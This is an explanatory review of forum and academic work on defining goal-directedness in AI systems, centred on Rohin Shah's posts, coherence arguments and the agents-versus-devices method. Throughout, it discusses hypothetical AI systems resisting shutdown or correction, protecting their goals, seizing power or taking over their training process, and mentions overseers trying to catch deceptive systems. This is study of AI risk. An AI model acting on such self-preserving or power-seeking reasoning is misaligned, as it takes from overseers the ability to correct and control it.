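# Reviews of goal-directedness on the alignment forums, and whether later definitions used them

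## What goal-directedness means and why researchers wanted a definition

Goal-directedness is the property of acting in pursuit of a goal. A person walking to a station is goal-directed, unlike a stone rolling downhill, and most writers on the subject think the property comes in degrees. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because many predictions about dangerous AI assume a system that has a goal. Researchers did much of the work of defining it on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah tried to gather others' ideas there in posts from 2018 and 2019, as did Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman in a literature review of January 2021. LessWrong's reference page on the topic, *Goal-Directedness*, still described the property as "in need of formalization" in December 2024.

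### Why arguments about AI risk start from goals

Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk from March 2008, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. Omohundro takes an intelligent system to be one that tries to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its internal design. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own goal, and a capable robot will act to prevent it. The robot will also protect its goal from being changed, because its future actions would then no longer serve the present one. And it will gather resources, since these help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that money buys chess books and tutors, so a harmless-looking goal gives the robot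 a reason to rob banks.

A robot whose goal is only slightly wrong has the same reason to resist an engineer who comes to correct it as one whose goal is monstrous. This argument gives no reason to expect resistance from a system that pursues no goal, so it matters a great deal which kind of system people will build. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reduces the case to two steps, that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic systems of that power will seek more power. The post therefore first has to address what it means for a system to be an agent. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, likewise treat coherent, goal-directed behaviour as a prerequisite for the worry that an AI will pursue unintended goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises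 the formal arguments but still names power-seeking by artificial agents as a leading ground for concern.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's chess robot example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the program's own search space, where winning is a kind of board position and the power switch doesn't exist. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro was describing systems powerful enough to model the effects of their actions on the world at large, and the objection has much less force against those. "It has the goal of winning at chess" can be true of both kinds of machine, but only the second kind is cause for alarm, so a definition of goal-directedness needs to explain how they differ.

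### Policies, utility functions and expected utility

Most attempts to say it borrow three terms from decision theory. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in each situation. In the simplest case it is a function from states to actions, which LessWrong writes as π: S→A. A utility function gives each outcome, or each whole history of events, a number, with higher numbers for what the system prefers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers over the outcomes *o* that might follow, each weighted by its probability:

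EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, and is choosing between a sharp move and a quiet one. The sharp move wins half the time and loses half the time, so its expected utility is 0.5. The quiet move wins 20% of the time, draws 70% and loses 10%, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55. A player who maximises expected utility makes the quiet move. If the same player valued a draw at only 0.2, the quiet move's expected utility would be 0.34, and the sharp move would be better. An observer who knows these odds and sees a maximiser play the quiet move can therefore infer that the player values a draw at about 0.43 or more.

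Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of economics, to explain why a powerful system could be expected to maximise something. As the talk presents it, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses, and a system that can inspect and modify itself has an incentive to remove them first.

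Adam Shimi (2020) points out in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* that every system maximises some utility function, including systems that nobody would call goal-directed. For example, a chess player who resigns on the first move of every game perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to resigning at once and 0 to everything else. Saying that a system acts as if it maximises utility therefore rules out no behaviour. This is the vacuity problem, and any definition of goal-directedness that uses utility functions must address it.

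### Behaviour and structure

Some definitions are behavioural, meaning they are based only on what a system does or would do. Others are structural, which many authors call mechanistic, and are based on how the system works inside, for example whether it searches over plans.

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, closing a switch that turns on the heating. This keeps the room near 65 degrees and brings it back there after somebody opens a window, which looks a little like pursuing a goal. But the thermostat has no list of possible actions and doesn't predict what each would lead to. A structural definition that requires search will therefore exclude it, while a behavioural definition may well include it, perhaps at the bottom of the scale.

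A chess program that searches over moves fits a structural definition better. It lists the legal moves, works out the positions that could follow several turns ahead, scores those positions and plays the move that leads to the best score. Both structural and behavioural definitions can count this program as goal-directed. Now suppose its choices were copied into a table with one stored move for every position. Nobody could build such a table, but it would have the same policy as the program, so a purely behavioural definition has to classify them the same way. A structural definition can separate them, since the table never searches.

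Mark Xu (2021), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, gives a more realistic example, in which a program that solves mazes may use many good rules of thumb or run a depth-first search, following each path to its end before backing up. Xu compares this with honesty in people. Behavioural honesty means usually saying what is true, while mechanistic honesty means caring about being truthful. One would expect someone who is only behaviourally honest to be more likely to lie when lying benefits them.

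That comparison suggests why safety researchers find it hard to settle for either sort of definition. AI systems cause harm through their behaviour, which favours defining goal-directedness by behaviour. But nobody can watch a system in every situation it will meet, and knowing that it contains a stored goal and a search process might be the best available guide to what it will do in untested situations. Researchers were still drawing this distinction in 2026, when *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposed tests to tell the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information.

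Shimi lists several practical uses for a definition, and the most concrete concern the overseer, the person or program that monitors an AI during training. An overseer who wants to check for goal-directedness needs a specification of what to check for. Some researchers also hope to catch deceptive systems indirectly, on the theory that deceiving one's trainers takes long-term planning. An overseer could then look for long-term goals, but would need a definition of those too. Shimi would have counted an agreed list of examples with different levels of goal-directedness as progress, or a breakdown of the concept into simpler informal parts, even without a mathematical formula. Forum users call this work "deconfusion", which means making a concept clear enough that people can discuss it without talking nonsense.

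### Dennett's three stances

Nearly everyone in the debate cites Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), a philosophical precursor to the behavioural side. The paper distinguishes three strategies, or stances, that a person might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. People do this when they say that a branch will break under the snow. In principle, one could predict the computer's move by tracing electrical energy through every component, but there are too many variables to do this in practice.

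Taking the design stance means predicting a machine's behavior from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. A typist knows that a bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. Someone who had the chess computer's program could work out its reply by following the instructions. These predictions fail if the machine breaks down, which one can foresee only from the physical stance.

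Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. Their opponents instead worked out the most rational move, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the machine had about the position, and expected the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It adds to the design stance the assumption that the design is good. It fails where the design has weaknesses, so a bad program will surprise an opponent who expects it to play rationally. The same strategy works for animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about the brains of mice.

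Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought that doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced, because the predictions are the same whatever one calls the things ascribed. In his view, the choice of stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

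A stance is justified, then, if it improves prediction. On Dennett's account, the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think the system is well designed for its ends and when prediction from the other two stances is impractical. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes, tests the stance by whether it predicts behaviour successfully and more efficiently than the alternatives. This partly addresses the vacuity problem. The law of gravity already predicts everything a falling stone will do, so saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not improve the prediction.

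Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and to say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that talk of wants must explain something a physical account would miss. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so "it wants food" captures what they have in common. The usual thermostat has one mechanism behind everything it does, so by that standard talk of its wants explains nothing further.

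Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. This is awkward for anyone worried about AI, because a system could stop being an intentional system once a cleverer observer could predict it from its design, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. Researchers who wanted to build on Dennett had to decide whose predictions count and how to measure which strategy predicts better, and his 1971 paper gives no formula for either.

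### How research works on the two forums

Most of this discussion took place in public posts, and how those posts circulate affects what became of the reviews. LessWrong is a general web forum whose team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for alignment researchers. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that everything posted there also appears automatically on LessWrong. Alignment Forum members can also promote selected LessWrong posts to their forum. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership at between 50 and 100 people in about 2021 and expressed the hope that the site would become "the archive and library of the field".

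The same FAQ favors publishing immediately over publishing in journals. According to *Welcome and FAQ*, readers vote on a post after it appears, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which the two sites count separately. Authors often arrange related posts in an ordered series called a sequence. Readers criticize posts in the comments, sometimes within hours, and authors do not always revise the text in response. In a comment on Shimi's post of November 2020, Vladimir Nesov objected to a passage claiming that an agent inside the world cannot hold an exact model of it. Shimi offered a new wording, but Nesov found the same error in it. The post still contains the original passage, so anyone who doesn't read the comments will miss the correction.

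So much new work was appearing that researchers also relied on digests. Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 to send out weekly summaries of new work, with opinions. *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* reports that it had 2,443 subscribers three years later. Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter*, collects 173 issues on the forum, including number 135, "Five properties of goal-directed systems". Some subscribers will have read only the newsletter's summary of a long post.

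*LW Team Updates November 2019* (2019) announced "pingbacks", an automatic list beneath each forum post of the other posts that link to it. The feature began as an experiment and at first showed only the five linking posts with the most karma. These links are the closest thing the forums have to a citation index. Raemon's *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023) used them to rank the posts of 2022. The top post, an essay on why AI is likely to prove lethal, had 158, and a literature review of threat models had 13. But a link is weak evidence that a writer built on a post, because writers also link to posts they reject, or link instead of explaining an idea themselves, and the list doesn't distinguish these cases. It also misses anyone who took an idea without linking.

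By 2020 the discussion of goals had spread over many posts and comment threads. *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, calls it one of the "big discussions" in AI safety of 2018–2020. The page lists questions that show how confusing the vocabulary had become, such as whether utility maximisers are goal-directed, and how "goal-directed", "coherent", "intelligent" and "expected utility maximizer" relate to one another and to variants of the last term that add a condition, such as a simple reward function.

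A new definition adds one more to the existing ones, and its author usually picks the examples it has to handle. A literature review can compare the definitions. It can show that two authors use the same word to mean different things, or that people who disagree about definitions agree about whether a thermostat is goal-directed. It can then turn such agreements into tests for other people's definitions. Academic papers routinely do part of this when they discuss earlier research. Forum posts have no such convention, and a reader commenting on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* wished that more of them would discuss earlier work.

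## Rohin Shah's posts of 2018 and 2019: intuitions in place of a definition

Shah's four posts on goal-directedness are part of *Value Learning*, a sequence about building AI that learns what people value. The most ambitious version of that plan is to give an AI the correct utility function. Shah had come to think this was too hard, and so asked why an AI should need a utility function at all. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah recalled that this question had been hard even to notice. Writers on AI risk assumed that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function over the long term, and often drew conclusions without mentioning the assumption.

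### The Misspecified Goal argument

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) begins with the argument that very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against the people who built them. Shah, who calls this the Misspecified Goal argument, accepts it for any AI that has goals and doubts only that a very intelligent AI must have them.

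A commenter asked whose argument this was. Shah had looked briefly for a good citation and found none, but he had heard the argument in many conversations. He assumed by default that it was the main reason people who shared MIRI's outlook without working there worried about AI. The commenter preferred a different argument, based on competition. Some humans pursue goals and will be tempted to build artificial agents that pursue those goals better than they can. The obvious way for everybody else to keep up is to build such agents too. If nobody knows how to specify goals correctly by then, the wrong goals will shape the future. This argument doesn't assume that intelligence implies goals. Shah thought it was a good argument and left it for a later post.

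Shah argues against two possible definitions of goal-directedness. The first requires a system to search over actions and choose the one that scores best on some measure of goodness. Shah points out that many humans are goal-directed although no goal for choosing actions is built into the brain, so this kind of search can't be a necessary condition. The second definition counts any system whose behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Shah devoted the next post to the problems with this definition.

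### Tic-tac-toe with the rules reversed

Shah's own suggestion comes from comparing two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which follows each possible move to the end of the game, assuming the opponent replies as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the current position in a table and plays the move listed there. The two programs make the same moves, but intuitively only the minimax player is "goal-driven".

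If the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player starts avoiding rows and still plays perfectly, because it takes the rules as an input. The table still holds the old moves, so when it has two crosses in a line and the third square is empty, it will complete the line and lose.

A behavioural definition seemed unable to separate a program that searches from a table of the program's moves. Shah's example offers a way out, which is to count what each would do in circumstances it has never met. Shah proposes that a system is goal-directed if there is some goal such that one can predict the system's behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it puts the weight on unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that matter for AI risk. People who expect an AI to resist being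 switched off are making a prediction of this kind, usually about a system that nobody has yet tried to switch off. (Shah added that the AI systems of 2018 were particularly bad at generalising to new situations.)

The example is less clear than it looks, though, because with the rules reversed, the table plays exactly as a minimax player would if its goal were to make three in a row, regardless of whether that wins. "It is trying to make three in a row" therefore correctly predicts the table's moves both before and after the change. The only goal Shah considers for the table is following its stored policy, which Shah sets aside as weird and complicated. To distinguish the table from such a player, one would need a situation for which the table has no entry, such as a four-by-four board.

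Another commenter suggested that goal-directed behaviour must have gone into making the table, even if none remains inside it. Shah agreed that some goal or specification had picked this behaviour out of the many possible ones, but said that the goal needn't be inside the AI or be long-term.

### Power-seeking, and the worry about ignorance

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah treats acquiring power and resources as a consequence of goal-directedness, not its definition, because power helps with a wide variety of goals, while a goal-directed system pursues one in particular. Acquiring power is still crucial to the argument for AI risk, since a system would probably have to gather power before it could cause a catastrophe. Shah found the idea that goal-directed systems acquire power most useful for thinking about inner optimisers, which are programs that a training process happens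 to find and that themselves optimise for something slightly different from what the training rewards. Such a program probably can't do major harm unless it takes over its training process, which sounds a lot like accumulating power.

Shah also suggests that we may say a system "has a goal" only because we don't know how it works. People used to explain rain by the wishes of a god and the complexity of living things by an intelligent designer. They stopped talking about purposes once they had theories that made better predictions. For example, we can predict how long an evolutionary change should take from the mathematics of natural selection, but not by modelling evolution as something that optimises reproductive fitness. Similarly, knowing that OpenAI Five, a system for playing a video game, is trying to win doesn't help us predict its weaknesses. But if we know that it learned by playing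 against itself, we can predict that it never came across certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly.

If the Misspecified Goal argument relied on this habit, its reasoning would be roughly that we don't know what a superintelligent system will do, so we should model it as pursuing a goal, so it will seize power. Shah doubts that anyone would endorse the argument in that form, but suspects that people slide into it because "pursuing a goal" is their default model for anything that does interesting things. In a later comment, Shah wrote that many people without technical training, including some of Shah's relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

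A claim that a system has a goal can mean either that the goal is the best model a poorly informed observer has, or that it predicts the system's behaviour in new situations with high accuracy. Only the second kind of claim supports the argument for AI risk. This distinction partly repairs Dennett's account, in which a thing is an intentional system only relative to somebody's predictive strategy. But Shah doesn't say how accurate the predictions have to be, or over what range of situations.

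### Three hard cases

An agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A" would count as goal-directed under a definition based on search, because it searches over its options and rates each one. It also passes Shah's prediction test, since anyone who knows its rule can predict what it will do in any situation. Shah excludes it only by refusing to call the rule a goal, and admits to not knowing what theoretical principle separates "pick actions that start with the letter A" from "human well-being", which is supposed to count as a goal.

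A commenter proposed requiring that the measure of goodness not depend on how the system represents its actions. The "A" agent fails this requirement because it will stop advancing if a programmer renames "advance" as "go forward", even though the action has the same effects as before. The commenter then asked for an example of a system that runs a search but isn't goal-directed for some other reason. Shah broadly agreed but gave no such example, so the patch may be a good one, at least for this family of cases.

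The prediction test works better on the constantly twitching robot that Shah introduced in the next post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). One reader worried that such a robot could be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might gather resources to keep itself going. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat, but replied that this robot could just be a random number generator connected to some motors. If someone comes to unplug it, we would predict from the goal of twitching as much as possible that it will resist, but it will just keep twitching until the power fails. The prediction is wrong, so by this test the robot isn't goal-directed.

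The approval-directed agent caused the most argument. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to goal-directed behaviour, and it strongly influenced Shah, who wanted a concept of goal-directedness that excluded Arthur.

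Shah explained why in a comment. Suppose an AI assistant pursues goal X because its user does. If the assistant switches to goal Y when the user does, then it was never really directed at X, only at whatever goal the user had. It also wouldn't have all the usual reasons to protect itself and its goal. Shah conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property, which might be something like pursuing the standard instrumental subgoals, or pursuing a goal that isn't defined in terms of someone else's. The first suggestion would make power-seeking part of the definition, which Shah had declined to do in the earlier post.

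Commenters on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* challenged its exclusion of approval-directed agents. Shah originally wrote that searching for the action with the most "goodness" was sufficient for goal-directedness. One commenter pointed out that expected approval is a kind of goodness, so this criterion would include the agents Shah meant to exclude. Shah changed the sentence, and the post now describes search as neither necessary nor sufficient. Another commenter asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal, and why approval-direction shouldn't be called a special kind of goal-directedness. Shah replied that they would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed", but still thought it important to distinguish agents that pursue other agents' goals. In a note in the body of the post, Shah still describes such agents as not goal-directed themselves.

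### How any behaviour maximises some utility function

The coherence post disputes an argument that Shah used to hear fairly often. It starts from coherence arguments, such as Omohundro's about exploitation, which show that an agent who breaks the rules of expected utility theory will lose out. A superintelligent agent would notice any such failure that humans could notice, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Expected utility maximisers seek power and resist correction. Therefore a superintelligent agent will too, simply because it is intelligent.

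Shah's reply is that the middle step tells us nothing. Given any policy at all, one can write down a utility function that the policy maximises. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the next action:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy receives 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021) describes an even simpler version, which gives 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other history.

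Suppose a robot runs for two steps and can either twitch or keep still at each, so there are four possible histories. Its policy is to twitch at the first step and keep still at the second.

| First step | Second step | Utility if only the observed history counts | Utility if each step that follows the policy counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| twitch | still | 1 | 2 |
| twitch | twitch | 0 | 1 |
| still | still | 0 | 1 |
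| still | twitch | 0 | 0 |

What the robot actually did scores highest in both columns, so the robot is a perfect utility maximiser. If it had kept still and then twitched, we could have changed the numbers so that this behaviour scored highest instead. The vacuity problem is that we can choose such numbers for any behaviour.

A commenter who had co-written a paper containing the construction pointed out that the step-by-step version, unlike the other, can fail if an action ends the run early. Suppose the robot runs for three steps unless its first twitch breaks it. Following the policy now earns 1, while keeping still throughout earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the robot's own policy is no longer the best one. Giving 0 for every later step once the robot has departed from its policy fixes this. Shah agreed. He had assumed a run with no end, where either version works.

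The trick was not new, and Shah thought it had appeared elsewhere. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky making the same point about Google Maps, that one could fit a utility function to its actions, "as to any set of actions", even though the software is not built to maximise any one quantity. Another reader had been calling the trick the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

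Shah discusses von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the expected utility theorem. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, that is, choices between uncertain outcomes. Nothing is uncertain in the robot's world, so the axioms require only that its preferences don't run in a circle, and a ranking with the observed history at the top easily meets that requirement. The theorem is still useful to someone who already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes, because it shows how to act on the two together, but it can't supply the ranking.

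Whether an agent looks irrational depends on what counts as an outcome. Omohundro's traveller, who keeps driving from city to city in a circle, looks irrational if outcomes are cities. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories with a lot of driving, and has lost nothing. One reader objected that people who make coherence arguments are thinking of preferences over states of the world, not histories. Shah agreed, but the conclusion then rests on an intuition from outside the theorem about what an AI will care about.

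### What the coherence post refutes

Shah argues against inferring goals from intelligence alone. An agent might know exactly how the world works and how to change it, yet never use this knowledge when choosing its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about people, not about rational agents in general. Defining an agent's preferences as whatever it would choose if it had long enough to think doesn't help either, because one could apply that definition to a thermostat or a rock. If these can't "choose", somebody has to explain what choosing is in a way that includes the AI.

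The point also affects the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. A function that gives each history a 1 or a 0 might mistakenly give 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. It would be slightly wrong, but nothing terrible would follow. Disaster is a risk when the function concerns a high-level matter, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and gets it wrong. Functions about such matters are a small and peculiar subset of all possible utility functions, and they are the ones that produce goal-directed behaviour.

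*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, since Omohundro starts by assuming that an AI has goals and only then derives that it will maximise utility. Shah also expects that a system which explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. The post doesn't argue that AI is safe. Shah wrote a year later that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions, not provable theorems, and was sad to find that the community still didn't seem to believe this.

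The commenter who had raised the problem of runs that end early also doubted that anyone could build the policies in Shah's examples. The commenter argued that a policy that is effectively random over histories has to be a lookup table, which would be larger than the physical universe. With two actions per step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories of 300 steps, or about 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The commenter concluded that real AI systems must be more compact, and suspected that real general intelligence, under physical limits, requires goal-directed behaviour. Shah answered that one could still build the randomly twitching robot, but accepted the broader point to the extent that it matched the economic argument in the next post.

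That reply seems fair but limited. The objection does rule out one of Shah's examples, an agent that follows a stored list of random actions for every possible history. But a random number generator fits on a chip, and one buildable example is enough to refute a claim about all agents. It doesn't show that a *useful* agent could lack goals, which is what the commenter cared about. Ronny Fernandez (2019, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*) and Grace (2021, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*) also tried to restore a link between coherence and goals.

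Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence Shah was answering, objected much later that the post missed how the argument works. He argued that developers train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for what it does. If the scores depend on later outcomes, training will penalise strategies that go round in circles, as Omohundro's traveller does, and the resulting systems will behave as if they had ranked desires. Another commenter replied that coherence leads to power-seeking only once somebody has shown that the agent cares about outcomes. The commenter thought a prediction about how developers will train AI was a perfectly good way to show this, but Shah's point was that the argument can't leave this step out.

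The same commenter imagined a play stock market in a class of unruly teenagers who don't care about ending up with play money and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. Obvious opportunities for profit would be everywhere, and no one would take them. An opponent answered that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded coherently. Both seem right about their own case, and they disagree over whether AI development will resemble a market that removes incoherent traders.

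How much of this counts against Shah depends partly on the post's title, which originally used "do not imply" instead of "do not entail". One reviewer thought the body of the post was strictly true but the title less so, because an agent that won't give away unlimited money for nothing is already somewhat goal-directed. According to Shimi, Campolo and Collman, Shah seemed to have convinced alignment researchers. The only pushback they found was against Shah's interpretation of the coherence arguments or the conclusions Shah drew, not against the criticism of utility functions as a way to represent goals.

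### Whether people will build goal-directed AI anyway

Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee goals, people may still build AI that has them. Shah's third post, of 5 January 2019, considers why they might, and the best reasons it gives are economic. People want AI to help them achieve their own goals, so it seems natural to build AI that pursues goals. Shah notes that this shows only that the human and the AI *together* should be goal-directed. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe. If the AI is much more intelligent than the person, it will probably be best to delegate nearly every decision to it, and the AI may then look goal-directed.

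The other economic reason is that a system pursuing a goal can find methods no human would have thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with move 37. Shah knew of few other ways to exceed human performance, and thought this was a good argument but also a reason to look for alternatives. For example, an AI could learn to reason as humans do and then reason for longer than a human could.

Shah found the other reasons less convincing. One was that reinforcement learning seems likely to produce goal-directed agents, since its mathematics is about maximising total reward. But the agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and they trained in separate episodes, so Shah expected any goals they had to extend no further than the current episode. A commenter doubted this, since a system that had learned to value something might keep valuing it after the episode ended. Shah replied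 that training would select against a system that used one episode to prepare for later ones, because it would get less reward. Another reason was that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed, but they are only one example, or one of a few if octopuses and other clever animals count, and evolution produced all of them.

The last reason is that a goal makes an AI predictable, much as we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win at chess without predicting his moves. Shah found this reason baffling because it seemed to justify building a dangerous system on the grounds that people could then foresee the catastrophe.

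Shah concluded that people would build goal-directed AI by default, and so should look for other ways to get what it offers. Two days later, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah listed some candidates. One is an AI that takes requests in ordinary language and has enough common sense not to stop its user from changing the request. Another is corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people. A third is Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal in which many limited systems divide up the work. One system might spend an hour producing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leave instructions for whatever comes after.

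Shah saw that each of these could be redescribed as pursuing a single goal. The common-sense assistant, for example, could have the goal of following orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge crazy. Shah didn't want the proposals in that form, because it raises the old question of what happens if the goal is slightly wrong. Shah hoped for systems whose way of reasoning makes them safe, so that the question wouldn't make sense. But after the coherence post, these redescriptions are unsurprising, since everything can be described as pursuing some goal. Shah would have needed a definition of goal-directedness to show that such a description is wrong for these systems and right for others.

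In the comments, Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic about AI with and without goals, partly because goal-directed agents at least come with a body of theory, and found it "really confusing" to think about corrigible agents in relation to goal-directed ones. Shah strongly agreed, and called this the biggest downside of trying to build agents without goals. Adrià Garriga-Alonso suggested that the standard example of AI without goals is a logic program that tries to prove or disprove statements. Shah agreed, except when someone asks the program which action would maximise some function and then has it act on the answer, which makes the resulting behaviour goal-directed. The program is the same in both cases, so goal-directedness would have to be a property of the whole arrangement rather than of the program.

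Steven Byrnes asked about an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about and learns by watching people. Shah answered that a system that optimises a known utility function is clearly goal-directed, and one that doesn't maximise any simple utility function is not. He wasn't sure about systems in between, like the one Byrnes had described, whose goal comes from somebody else. Approval-directed agents raise the same difficulty, which Shah had still not resolved.

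### What the posts left undone

Shah was open about lacking a definition. In the coherence post, Shah put the word "definition" in quotation marks and explained that some behaviour falls outside the category of goal-directed behaviour mainly because Shah had let "fuzzy intuitions" define it. Fernandez took goal-directed behaviour in Shah's sense to be "basically what you intuitively think it is". Intuitions were enough for Shah's purpose, because one clear counterexample refutes a general claim, and hardly anyone would intuitively say that a random twitch pursues a goal.

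Shah's intuitive account doesn't give an overseer enough to decide whether a particular AI is goal-directed. The prediction test is the closest to usable, but it needs a list of permitted goals that Shah couldn't supply, and it has no scale for systems that are goal-directed only to some degree. Shah examined and rejected one formal proposal, expected utility maximisation, but didn't compare rival definitions. When a commenter mentioned Laurent Orseau's attempt to distinguish agents from devices, Shah answered the rest of the comment but not that part.

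## Rival definitions, 2018 to 2020

Before Shah's posts, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had tried in *Agents and Devices* to turn the choice between Dennett's stances into a calculation. Shah left that paper unanswered. Over the next two years, other researchers proposed several more definitions. Some were replies to Shah, while others started from a different question and ran into the same problem of vacuity.

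### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues ask which of two kinds of description makes a system's observed behaviour more probable. The system receives an input and gives an output at each step. An observer can describe it as a device, which is a rule that leads straight from what has happened so far to the next output, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". The observer can also describe it as an agent, by naming a utility function and working out which outputs would maximise it.

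There are many possible devices and many possible agents, so the method averages over each class. Let M_d be the probability that devices, on average, would have produced the observed outputs, with more plausible devices counting for more. Let M_g be the same average for agents. Before watching the system, the observer gives each class a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

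P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In the ideal version of the method, a device whose description takes ℓ bits in some programming language gets a plausibility weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. Utility functions can be weighted in the same way. A utility function that lists everything the system did is very long, so it adds almost nothing to M_g. Agents can also make mistakes. Each takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise, and the method averages over every ε from 0 to 1.

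The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its path and then calculated whether an agent or a device explained it better. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the next cell. That made 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion. Agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

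| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | device | near certainty |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | agent, if agents may change goals | near certainty |
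| 100 random moves | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy walk to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect walk to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was harder to reach and a simple device was unlikely to get there by accident. The random path shows a limit of the method. Neither class predicts it well, but the calculation divides all the probability between the two, so the device class comes out ahead because it predicts the path slightly less badly.

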